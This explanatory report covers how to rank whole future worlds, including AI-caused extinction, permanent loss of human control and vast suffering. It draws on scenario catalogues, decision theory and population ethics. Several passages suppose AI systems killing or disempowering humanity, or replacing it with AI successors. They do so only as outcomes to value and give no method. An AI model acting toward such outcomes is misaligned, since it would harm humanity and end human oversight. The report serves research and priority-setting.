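# Ranking whole future worlds with and without an AI catastrophe

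## What it means to rank whole future worlds

Ranking future worlds means ordering complete possible futures from best to worst. People who set priorities about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) do this regularly, mostly without saying so. A foundation that spends its whole budget on preventing human extinction has judged, at least roughly, how much worse a future without humans would be than the futures it hopes for. A government that accepts some chance of disaster in exchange for faster growth has made a similar judgement using different estimates.

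Here, a world is a complete possible future: everyone who ever lives in it, how their lives go, and how long things last. An election, a new medicine or a treaty is an event that may help determine which world comes about, not a world itself. A catastrophe world is one in which advanced AI has caused human extinction, permanent human loss of control, or lasting harm on a comparable scale.

### The main kinds of AI catastrophe

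Extinction is the easiest outcome to define, since it means that no living human remains. How it would come about is harder to explain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live far apart and in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster need not kill everyone. Anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the possible routes by who, if anyone, intends the killing: a state, another institution, a single person or the AI itself. Their category covers the death of "all or almost all" humans. The word "almost" matters a good deal when ranking worlds, because a few thousand survivors might in time repopulate the planet.

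The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of such a loss "in the very near term". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that control could also be lost slowly, without any single breakthrough, as machines replace human work and thought and human influence over society's main systems erodes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual accounts, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Either way, the people who lose control may stay alive and even rich. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent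 when humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, and they allow that this could happen amid material prosperity.

Lasting suffering is the least familiar of the three. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks as events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. An AI with vengeful goals could cause such suffering deliberately. It could also arise by accident, for instance if a spacefaring civilisation ran large computations on artificial minds that can suffer, or simulated evolution in such detail that the simulated animals felt pain. The closest precedent the guide gives is factory farming, which was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020. The guide considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction.

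Writers on the subject often call all of this existential catastrophe, meaning an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Extinction is one kind, but an existential catastrophe can also happen without it. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the case of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as humans conserve giant pandas.

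This report uses six example worlds. Longer lists exist, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but six are enough to show the main disagreements.

- **World A:** humans keep control of advanced AI, and prosperity is wide and lasting.
- **World B:** nobody builds superintelligence, and human life goes on much as today.
- **World C:** humans live comfortably, but AI systems hold power permanently.
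- **World D:** humans are gone, and conscious AI systems live good lives.
- **World E:** humans are gone, and no conscious being remains.
- **World F:** a large population, human or artificial, suffers for a very long time.

Worlds C to F are catastrophe worlds if AI brought them about. The letters do not rank the worlds. Reasonable people will disagree over whether World D is worse than World C, and some would put World D above World B.

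### How good, how likely, and what an action changes

In 2023 hundreds of scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that asks the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. A person could decline to sign it for three unrelated reasons. She might think extinction is less bad than the signatories do, think it is very unlikely, or agree that it is both bad and likely but doubt that anything people do now will change the odds.

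Public argument about AI catastrophe is mostly about how likely it is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. The two could disagree about that number and still rank the six worlds in the same order.

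A little notation keeps the questions apart. Give each possible world a value *v* and a probability *p*. The expected value of the future is then the sum of value times probability over all the worlds:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

An action leaves the values alone and changes the probabilities. Writing Δ*p* for each change, the gain from the action is

gain = Δ*p*₁*v*₁ + Δ*p*₂*v*₂ + … + Δ*p*ₙ*v*ₙ

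The probabilities of all the worlds add up to one, so an action that makes one world less likely must make at least one other more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that World A is worth 100, World E is worth 0 and World F is worth −100. Two policies that each move one percentage point of probability out of World E reduce extinction risk by the same amount, but expected value rises by 1 if that probability goes to World A and falls by 1 if it goes to World F.

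A future with humanity in it may be better or worse than one without. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore treat it as an open question whether preventing extinction improves the long-term future, and they argue for the answer in their title, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, also separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future would be if it does.

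The same confusion can arise within a single comparison. An evaluator (the member of the public, specialist or AI model judging the worlds) may rate World A lower because it sounds too good to come true. But how likely World A is should not affect the judgement of how good it would be if it came true.

### Why an order is not enough

Suppose a woman planning her Saturday likes a sunny walk in the hills best, an afternoon in the museum next, and a walk in the rain least. This is an ordinal ranking, which orders outcomes from best to worst but doesn't show how much better one is than another. It would be enough if she could simply pick one of the three outcomes.

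But she has to choose between the hills and the museum before she knows the weather, and with a 70% chance of sun, her order of preference isn't enough to decide. Suppose the sunny walk is worth 100 and the wet one 0, so that going to the hills has an expected value of 70. If the museum is worth 90, she should go to the museum. If it is worth 40, she should go to the hills, even though she ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases.

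She needs a value scale, which gives each outcome a number, with meaningful gaps between the numbers. She can find the museum's number by asking what chance of sun would make her indifferent between the museum and the gamble on the weather. If the answer is 90%, the museum scores 90. The end points are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, but the ratios between the gaps are not. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions has such a scale and chooses as if to maximise expected value on it.

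If we simplify drastically and assume only three worlds are possible, deciding whether to build superintelligence has the same form as the Saturday problem. Suppose World A is rated 100, World E is rated 0, and World B is the safe option. Someone who rates World B at 90 should refuse any gamble between A and E in which the risk of E exceeds 10%, while someone who rates it at 10 should accept any risk up to 90%. Both prefer A to B and B to E, so a survey that recorded only the order of their preferences would show no disagreement.

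Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use this kind of choice to define how much better one future is than another. A near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain. They recognize that this makes their own thesis hard to accept. They hold that most futures, including many that look wonderful, achieve less than half of the value possible, so one should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of many of those wonderful-looking futures. A reader who would reject that gamble has a reason to doubt the thesis, or has at least learned how she values these futures relative to each other.

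Extinction is a convenient zero for such a scale, but anyone who thinks World F is worse than World E needs negative numbers too. Moorhouse and MacAskill also acknowledge that, on some moral views, certain pairs of outcomes can't be compared. Someone who holds such a view may still be able to rank World A above World E, but she can't rank all six worlds, so she can't put them all on one scale.

### Whole worlds or single features

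People are asked to rank whole worlds because the value of one feature, such as whether everyone has a job or how long people live, depends on the others. Asking about one feature at a time would be easier, but it would miss this. A long life is good in World A but horrific in World F. Mass unemployment is a disaster where people live on wages, but may be pleasant where they don't.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, noticed something similar when he read descriptions of ideal societies. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he discusses a summary of the novel *Walden Two*, whose characters work about four hours a day, choose a new workplace whenever they like and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. Nearly every sentence of the summary sounded to him like an improvement on life today, but together they made him picture fake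 smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky also reports on a survey he ran of several hundred people. No full description of a utopia reached an average of 4 on a 5-point scale, but single properties, such as nobody going hungry and there being no violent conflict, scored 4.5 or more. Combining features people liked had apparently produced a world they liked less. The survey was informal, however, and the full descriptions may have scored lower because they were longer and gave people more to object to. The best-scoring utopia fits this explanation, since its description stressed freedom of choice and left daily life mostly to the imagination.

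Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect real interaction. They suggest that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors (happiness, freedom, diversity and so on) rather than a sum, in which case one serious flaw can remove most of the value. Suppose there are five factors, each scored between 0 and 1. A world that scores 0.81 on all five has a product of about 0.35. A world that scores 1 on four and 0.05 on the fifth has the same average, but its product is only 0.05. If the five scores are drawn at random, the average score is 0.5 and the average product is about 0.03.

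Whether values add or multiply affects how good World C is, because its people have lost control but kept their comforts. If values add, they have lost only one good thing, but if values multiply, losing control may remove nearly all the value of what they kept. The product is a toy model, though, and it can't represent World F, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a result below zero.

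The first problem with judging whole worlds is that nobody can really picture one. Karnofsky thinks that concrete descriptions of a much better world tend to seem dull, uniform and alien, while abstract ones are too vague to move anyone. He adds that a description of life today might well have seemed nightmarish to most people a thousand years ago. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that bias easily affects judgements that neither experience nor theory constrains, such as those about the far future.

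Members of an online forum voted on a question about extinction in March 2025, and one of them, William Kiely, objected to a footnote in *Discussion Thread* (2025). As he read it, a takeover in which AI wiped out humanity would not count as extinction so long as the AI went on existing. He ignored the footnote and voted using the ordinary meaning of extinction. Toby Tremlett, who could edit the text, replied that worlds with morally valuable digital minds should count as non-extinction. The exchange was about the difference between World D and World E, and some people had voted before anyone clarified it.

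Descriptions of both good and bad worlds leave gaps. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful scenarios for the time after AI matches human abilities, finds that they tend to describe the eventual outcome and skip the dangerous period before it. The one-line description of World A likewise leaves open whether a terrible war came first. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that extinction-level scenarios lack a clear story because they contain so many unknowns. Evaluators will fill such gaps with their own assumptions, so two evaluators may rank different worlds under the same name.

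Rating single features avoids most of these difficulties, but the ratings then have to be combined, and the choice between adding and multiplying them can matter more than the ratings themselves. Whole worlds are therefore the right thing to compare, provided that the descriptions include the details the comparison depends on. Feature ratings are still useful as a check. If someone ranks World C above World A but says that human control matters most to her, she has probably misread one of the descriptions.

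### The steps of the task

No single discipline does this work. When Karnofsky looked for a social science of utopias, the only relevant field he found was Utopian Studies, which has its roots in literary criticism. The evidence on ranking worlds comes from moral philosophy, decision analysis, survey experiments, economic models and studies of what AI models prefer. These fields seldom cite one another, so their results have to be fitted together by hand. In order, the steps are:

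1. Choose the worlds and describe them fully enough that evaluators have the same worlds in mind.
2. Choose a standard of value, meaning a rule for what makes one world better than another, or choose several and see where they disagree.
3. Design comparisons that reveal the sizes of the gaps as well as the order.
4. Put the comparisons to evaluators: members of the public, specialists, AI models.
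5. Look for evaluator bias, that is, systematic shifts in the answers that come from the evaluator or the wording and have no bearing on how good the worlds are, and correct for it where possible.
6. Combine the resulting values with probabilities, and with estimates of what each action would change, to decide how much risk to accept and what to work on.

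## Choosing and describing the worlds to compare

Several authors have already drawn up sets of AI futures that evaluators could rank. Reusing one would save work, but these authors wrote them for other purposes, such as starting a public debate or preventing disasters, and left out details that a ranking depends on.

### Existing catalogues of AI futures

The twelve scenarios in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* differ mainly in who is in charge. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. In one scenario, an AI rules openly as a benevolent dictator. In another, an AI intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. In others, humans confine a superintelligence and live off its inventions, or an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around who feel like zoo animals. In three, nobody builds a superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research,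 people return to a pre-technological life, or humanity destroys itself first. Tegmark wanted people to ask what they want to happen instead of what will happen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *superintelligence survey*, which asked his readers that question.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, is modeled on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo that described five worlds corresponding to different answers to some open problems in computing and cryptography. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. In Futurama, AI remains a tool and does mostly good, while in AI-Dystopia much the same technology brings surveillance, mass job losses and entrenched inequality. In Singularia, self-improving AIs look after humans like benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they kill everyone. Aaronson and Barak chose extreme cases, did not try to cover every possibility and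 gave no probabilities.

Unlike Impagliazzo's worlds, the AI worlds don't correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another. Aaronson and Barak concede that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the cyborgs were, Aaronson replied that their world would belong under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether you think life as a cyborg is heaven, hell or neither. This makes the set hard to use for ranking, because if a world counts as Futurama only when it turns out well, ranking it above AI-Dystopia only repeats the definition.

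Globaia's *How It Could Go* avoids some of this by charting 26 outcomes on two axes, with how much control humans keep on the horizontal and how well they fare on the vertical. Readers can also add eight routes to an AI takeover. World C, where people are comfortable but powerless, gets its own corner. But both axes are only about humans, so Worlds D and E, which contain none, would fall on the same spot. A world where people prosper and keep control while billions of conscious AI systems suffer would land in the best corner.

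The forum survey *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* covers only hopeful futures, in five clusters:

- abundance that makes cooperation pay
- a liberal order in which anyone can leave a community they dislike
- a waiting period in which humanity keeps its options open
- a bargain that leaves humans a limited share of the universe
- AI systems that work out what people would want on reflection

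Its author describes these as ingredients that can be combined, and some of them are processes with no particular result. A right to leave your community, for example, doesn't determine what the communities are like, so it doesn't specify a single world to rate. The author also left out visions in which humanity hands the future to flourishing AI successors, because people disagree sharply about whether such a future is positive. That disagreement is a good reason to include World D in a ranking.

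Sets that sort futures by cause are more useful for prevention. Barak's later essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), lists misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" with no single cause. He wants to compare the remedies, since restricting access to AI may reduce misuse while concentrating power. His loss-of-control category is too broad for ranking because it includes both disempowerment and mass harm. Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) distinguishes a single dominant superintelligence, several rivals, an ecosystem of interdependent and virtually unstoppable systems, and AI that never reaches the human level. Which of these comes about depends on six constraints, including limits on energy efficiency and on AI's ability to redesign itself. The four scenarios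 do not determine how well anyone lives.

The most serious gap in these catalogues is AI consciousness. In Tegmark's Descendants scenario, AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy children. The summary describes how the humans feel, but not whether the AIs feel anything. If the AIs live good conscious lives, this is World D, and if they feel nothing, it may be World E. Isaac Grosof made a related objection to Aaronson and Barak's post, which separates Singularia from Paperclipalypse by what happens to humans. Grosof cares whether any beings, human or not, live joyful lives. Neither Tegmark's twelve scenarios nor Aaronson and Barak's five worlds include anything like the vast, lasting suffering of World F, and neither set specifies how many beings exist or how long the world lasts.

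### Building worlds by combination

Morphological analysis, a method devised by the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, is a more systematic way to list possible futures than writing down whichever ones come to mind. Johansen describes five steps in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*: state the problem, break it into parameters with a complete set of possible values for each, lay out every combination, remove the inconsistent ones, and choose from the rest.

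Six parameters with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, too many to examine one by one. But a contradiction between two values rules out every combination containing both. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 16 pairs of values, so 240 checks are enough to find every contradictory pair. Johansen reports that these checks often remove more than 90% of the combinations.

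A small version for future worlds could use four parameters: whether humans are alive or gone, whether humans or AI systems hold power, whether any AI systems are conscious, and whether conscious lives are good, mixed, terrible or non-existent. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. Some are impossible, because humans can't be both gone and in power, and conscious lives can't be non-existent if humans are alive or any AI systems are conscious. Removing these leaves 19.

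Three of the 19 combinations are still impossible. If humans are gone and no AI is conscious, then (ignoring animals) nobody is left to have a good, mixed or terrible life. Checking pairs of values misses this because any two of them are compatible, so someone has to read through the combinations that pass. Worlds A to F are six of the 16 that remain. A world of happy humans and suffering AI systems also doesn't fit unless the last parameter has separate values for humans and AI systems.

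Published studies show how much the set of futures depends on the parameters chosen. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) describes possible futures for Earth a thousand years ahead to work out what signs of technology astronomers should look for on other planets. The study combined two kinds of economy (scarcity or plenty), four kinds of rule (by one, few, all or none) and two kinds of society (hierarchical or distributed), then matched the results with possible technologies and merged similar cases. Of the ten resulting futures, four keep growing, three are stable without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, and one swings between growth and collapse. None involves human extinction, which the study excluded from the start.

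*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied the method to AI. Ten of its dimensions have three possible conditions and four have four, which gives 3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544 combinations but only 981 pairs of conditions to check. The dimensions include the speed of progress, the region that develops advanced AI first and the strength of international governance. They describe the path to advanced AI but not what life is like afterwards, so many worlds of different value could follow from any one combination.

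*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) automates scenario building in a study of paths to net-zero emissions. An AI model simulates a panel of experts who agree on the scenarios' dimensions, the possible states of each dimension and how the dimensions interact. A probabilistic analysis then generates consistent pathways. This is cheaper than assembling real experts, but if a study also uses AI models as evaluators, the same model might evaluate worlds it created.

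### The six worlds in full

Johansen distinguishes classes of scenario from specific cases. For example, "strategic attack" is a class, and military planners test their forces against specific attacks within it. The one-line versions of Worlds A to F are also classes, and evaluators need a specific case of each.

All six worlds below share the same history up to 2050 and then last a million years. Any world with conscious humans or AI systems has ten billion of them at any time. Both numbers are arbitrary, but keeping them the same across worlds prevents an evaluator from preferring World A to World C just because she pictures more people in it. In Worlds A, B, C and F, animals live much as they do now.

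- **World A:** Ten billion humans live long, healthy and varied lives, and poverty and war are very rare. They govern themselves, and they can change or switch off their AI systems, which are far more capable than people but not conscious.
- **World B:** Ten billion humans live with today's mixture of wealth and poverty, health and illness, peace and war. Human governments and institutions hold power. Nobody ever builds superintelligence, and no AI system is conscious.
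- **World C:** Ten billion humans are as healthy, rich and safe as those in World A. AI systems, which are not conscious, make every important decision about society, and humans can never take that power back.
- **World D:** All humans and other animals die in 2050, quickly and without pain. Ten billion conscious AI systems then govern themselves and enjoy their lives as much as the people of World A enjoy theirs.
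- **World E:** All humans and other animals die in 2050, quickly and without pain. AI systems hold power and keep their machines running, but none of them is conscious, and no conscious being ever exists again.
- **World F:** Five billion humans and five billion conscious AI systems spend most of their lives in severe pain. Other AI systems, which are not conscious, hold power, and nobody can end the suffering or escape it.

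With these details fixed, some pairs of worlds differ in only one way. Worlds A and C differ in who decides, and Worlds D and E differ in whether anyone is there to experience the future.

The set contains no world in which a small group of humans rules everyone else, which Barak would call a bad future even if people were well off. It also leaves out civilisational collapse, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat separately from extinction. Adding worlds would fill these gaps but make more work for evaluators. Johansen cites advice that decision makers can handle four scenarios at most. Showing two worlds at a time avoids this limit, but six worlds already make 15 pairs, and ten would make 45.

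### What to put in a description

A detail belongs in the description if changing it could reasonably change someone's ranking. For example, the description should include whether the AI systems are conscious, but not the name of the company that built them.

Evaluators can imagine different worlds when the descriptions have too little detail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, compared a "Business as Usual" scenario with a "Pragmatic Mitigations" scenario. According to the paper, the descriptions were so brief that different experts may have had different policies in mind, which adds noise to the comparison.

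Too much detail is also a problem, because an evaluator who finds the story behind a world silly may stop taking that world seriously. Some AI scenarios are long stories, such as AI 2027, which traces one route from current systems to self-improving ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that supporters like such stories because critics have to identify the step they don't believe. Sceptics reply that a chain of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. If a story has ten independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. The probability of the story doesn't affect how good the final world is, so a description for ranking can leave out most of the plot.

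It is harder to decide whether to state the cause of the catastrophe. Any of the routes to extinction that Critch and Tsimerman describe could end in World E, with the same million years without conscious life. An evaluator might still rate the world lower if humanity was murdered than if it died by accident. She may believe that the murder makes the world worse, which is a coherent view, since a world includes its history. Or the word "murder" may have made her angry, and a single answer can't show which reason explains her rating. Stating the cause can also lead her to assume other things, such as that AI systems that killed humanity on purpose must also be cruel to one another. It is safer to leave the cause out unless the study is about causes, in which case the two worlds should differ only in the cause.

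Questions about probability, unlike rankings, have to include the cause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked researchers how likely it is that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That question can join the two outcomes because it asks for the chance that either happens. In a ranking, the same phrase would combine World C and World E into one option, even though some evaluators think World C is nearly as good as World A.

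Descriptions of the worlds should not hint at how likely each one is. Words such as "realistic", "runaway" and "dream" do this, and titles like Tegmark's "Conquerors" and "Enslaved God" also suggest whether a world is good or bad. Neutral labels and an opening such as "Suppose that this world has come about" are better.

Likelihood can also affect the comparison earlier, when someone chooses the worlds. *60+ Possible Futures* adds a reader's suggestion only if it seems at least 0.01% likely. Johansen's consistency check removes highly improbable combinations as well as contradictory ones, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues do the same, although they assign no probabilities to the ten futures they keep. Removing improbable worlds makes sense for planning, but for ranking it risks excluding an unlikely world whose value is extreme enough to affect the expected value of the future, so only contradictions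 should rule a world out at this stage.

### Why "no catastrophe" is a poor comparison

If readers are asked how much worse extinction would be than no catastrophe, they could take "no catastrophe" to mean World A, World B or World C. World C counts as a catastrophe world here, but readers who haven't seen the definition may well think otherwise, since everyone in it is alive, safe and rich.

Suppose two evaluators have the same values, and both rate World A at 100, World B at 40, World C at 20 and World E (extinction) at 0. They are asked how much value would be lost in extinction compared with "no catastrophe". One pictures World A as the world without a catastrophe and answers 100, while the other pictures World C and answers 20, so they appear to disagree by a factor of five. People with very different values can also give the same number because they are picturing different worlds.

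A third evaluator might sensibly take "no catastrophe" to mean a probability-weighted average of the worlds it covers. If she thinks Worlds A and B are equally likely and ignores World C, the average is 70. If she later decides that World A has only a 10% chance, the average falls to 46, though her view of how good each world is hasn't changed. Forecasts of doom are also ambiguous, because the meaning of "no doom" depends on which question the forecaster is answering. Globaia notes that people who give a probability of doom are answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, or whether things will just go very badly.

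Evaluators should therefore compare each future with one specific world, chosen to suit the decision. World E is the right choice for testing whether a future is better than nothing, and World A for measuring how much of a very good future would be lost. For general use, World B has the advantage that evaluators know roughly what it is like. It is also the natural alternative for anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence.

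The description of World B has to include the fact that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Without it, World B is easy to confuse with what will happen if nobody changes course. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined "Business as Usual" as organisations and governments continuing their existing practices without adding protections against AI risks. AI development continues in that scenario, and experts estimated how likely it was to cause catastrophic harm.

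### Rewriting a badly worded pair

Here is a question that someone might write in a hurry:

> Which is better? (1) Humanity avoids an AI catastrophe and flourishes. (2) Runaway AI wipes out humanity and replaces it.

Two careful readers could understand almost every part of it differently.

| Wording | One reader pictures | Another reader pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "avoids an AI catastrophe" | superintelligence under human control | no superintelligence at all |
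| "flourishes" | freedom and self-government | comfort under AI rule |
| "Runaway AI" | a film plot, not worth much thought | something she already expects |
| "wipes out" | years of terror | a sudden, painless end |
| "replaces it" | conscious successors | machines that feel nothing |
| no numbers given | a few more centuries | billions of years among the stars |

The question also gives away the expected answer, since "flourishes" is praise and "wipes out" is a threat. If the researcher wants to compare World A with World D, she could write this instead:

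> Suppose each of these worlds has come about. How likely it was does not matter. In **World 1**, ten billion humans are alive at any time for a million years from 2050. They live long, healthy and varied lives, and poverty and war are very rare. They govern themselves, and they can change or switch off their AI systems, which are far more capable than people but not conscious. Animals live much as they do now. In **World 2**, all humans and other animals die quickly and without pain in 2050. From then on, ten billion AI systems exist at any time for a million years. They are conscious, they govern themselves, and they enjoy their lives as much as the people of World 1 enjoy theirs. Taking into account everything that happens in each world, is one better than the other, or are they equally good?

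The new version is longer and duller, and many people will still dislike World 2 as soon as they read that everyone dies. The researcher can't avoid this, because everyone does die in it, but she can find out what else matters to them. If she replaces the last sentence of World 2 with "None of them is conscious", it becomes World E. An evaluator who thinks World 1 is slightly better than World 2 and enormously better than World E cares a great deal about whether the successors have experiences. One who sees no difference between World 2 and World E may care only about humans, or may not believe that an AI system could ever be conscious. To find out which, the researcher can ask afterwards whether anyone in World 2 was able to feel anything.

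## How the standard of value changes the order of the worlds

Two evaluators can agree on every fact about the six worlds and still rank them differently, because they disagree about what makes one world better than another. Four standards of value show how far the rankings can diverge. The first adds up everyone's welfare. The second does the same but gives suffering extra weight. The third is a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people alive now. The fourth is a bounded view, which puts a ceiling on the value of good things, so making a pleasant world bigger soon stops making it much better.

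### Six worlds, four orders

The figures below are invented. Happiness and suffering are totals for the whole million years, in arbitrary units, and they leave out animals. World D has twenty billion AI systems here instead of ten billion, because computers might support more minds than the number of people a planet can feed. Because the people of World C have no say in how society runs, they enjoy their comforts less than the people of World A do. The "people alive now" column gives the average number of good years those people have after 2050, assuming that medicine in Worlds A and C slows ageing enormously.

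| World | Happiness | Suffering | Total welfare | Suffering × 100 | People alive now | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5 | 995 | 500 | 1,000 | 95 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 | −390 | 40 | 6 |
| C | 600 | 20 | 580 | −1,400 | 600 | 80 |
| D | 2,000 | 30 | 1,970 | −1,000 | 0 | 70 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 50 | 300 | −250 | −29,950 | below 0 | −261 |

From best to worst, the orders are:

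- **Total welfare:** D, A, C, B, E, F
- **Suffering × 100:** A, E, B, D, C, F
- **People alive now:** A, C, B, D and E tied, F
- **Bounded:** A, C, D, B, E, F

World F comes last on all four standards, and World A comes first on three of them. World D drops from first place to a tie for fourth. The empty World E rises from fifth to second when suffering counts a hundred times as much.

Some of the agreement was inevitable, because World A has more happiness and less suffering than World C, so no exchange rate between happiness and suffering could put C ahead. The order of other pairs depends on the invented numbers. The hundredfold gap in happiness between Worlds A and B is a large assumption, and if B's happiness were 500 instead of 10, B would move above E on the suffering-weighted standard.

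### Adding up welfare

To apply the total view, score each life by how good it is for whoever lives it, with positive numbers for good lives, negative numbers for bad ones and zero for lives that are neither. The value of a world is the sum:

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

If happiness and suffering are all that matter to welfare, this comes to happiness minus suffering.

The best argument for the total view is that it counts everyone. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that all the consequences of our actions matter, and that their moral importance does not depend on when they happen. A century is one ten-thousandth of World A's million years, so judging that world by its first hundred years ignores nearly everyone in it.

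The total view also lets an evaluator ignore people whose lives are the same in both worlds. The average view doesn't, because whether a new life raises average welfare depends on how happy everyone else has been, including the ancient Egyptians. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

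Parfit also gave the best-known objection to the total view, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, there is some larger population of lives barely worth living that has a higher total and so counts as better. For example, suppose a computer program feels a thousandth of the happiness of a person in World A and never suffers. Ten trillion such programs would match the total happiness of World A's ten billion people, and any more would exceed it.

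*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement by 29 authors including Zuber and Venkatesh, argues that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Their reasons differ. According to a summary, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, some think the conclusion is true, while others think it makes no sense.

Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* keeps the sum but changes what goes into it. Mogensen describes a simple version in which each life gets two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. The evaluator adds up each score separately, compares the deep totals first and uses the trivial totals only to break a tie. World A then ranks above the programs however many there are, provided that their pleasures are trivial. The ranking therefore depends heavily on where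 the evaluator draws the line between trivial and deep goods.

A third approach is to subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from the value of each life before adding, so that lives barely worth living no longer raise the total. Thornley points out in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that a life good for the person living it but below the critical level then makes the world worse, and that enough of these mildly good lives are worse than a population of awful ones. This seems harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion.

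### Giving suffering extra weight

The second standard multiplies suffering by a weight *k* before subtracting it:

*V* = *H* − *kS*

With *k* = 1, this is the total view. A world ranks above the empty World E when its ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than *k*. That ratio is 200 for World A, about 67 for World D, 30 for World C and 2.5 for World B. As *k* rises, World B falls below World E first, then World C, then World D. World A overtakes World D at *k* = 40. When *k* is above 200, World E is the best of the six.

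Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* offers reasons to choose a high *k*. He argues that people who believe happiness can outweigh suffering rarely explain what they mean by it. When one being is in agony and another is blissful, the bliss does nothing for the one in agony. He also uses Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a basement, and some citizens leave when they find out.

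Mogensen doubts that the story supports this standard. Readers may sympathise with those who leave because using the child this way is wrong, whatever the balance of happiness and suffering. He imagines a case in which the child lives in a far-off country and contributes nothing to the city's happiness, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness. He does not have the same reaction to this case.

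He offers a stronger argument for giving some suffering overriding weight, though he doesn't endorse the conclusion. The first premise is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives, meaning lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough lousy lives can outweigh any number of wonderful ones. He also assumes that all populations are comparable, that betterness is transitive, and that people who are the same in both populations don't affect the comparison.

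From these premises he first shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. If one tortured life were at least as good as, say, a thousand lousy ones, then ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the first premise. He then shows that one tortured life outweighs any number of wonderful ones, because enough lousy lives outweigh the wonderful ones, and one tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives.

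No finite *k* can represent this conclusion. The table can't test it either, because it doesn't show whether World A's 5 units of suffering are countless headaches or a few lives of torture. If each person in World A lives for a thousand years, about ten trillion people will live there over the million years. Even if each has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of a life of torture, about ten will live such lives, and World A ranks below World E.

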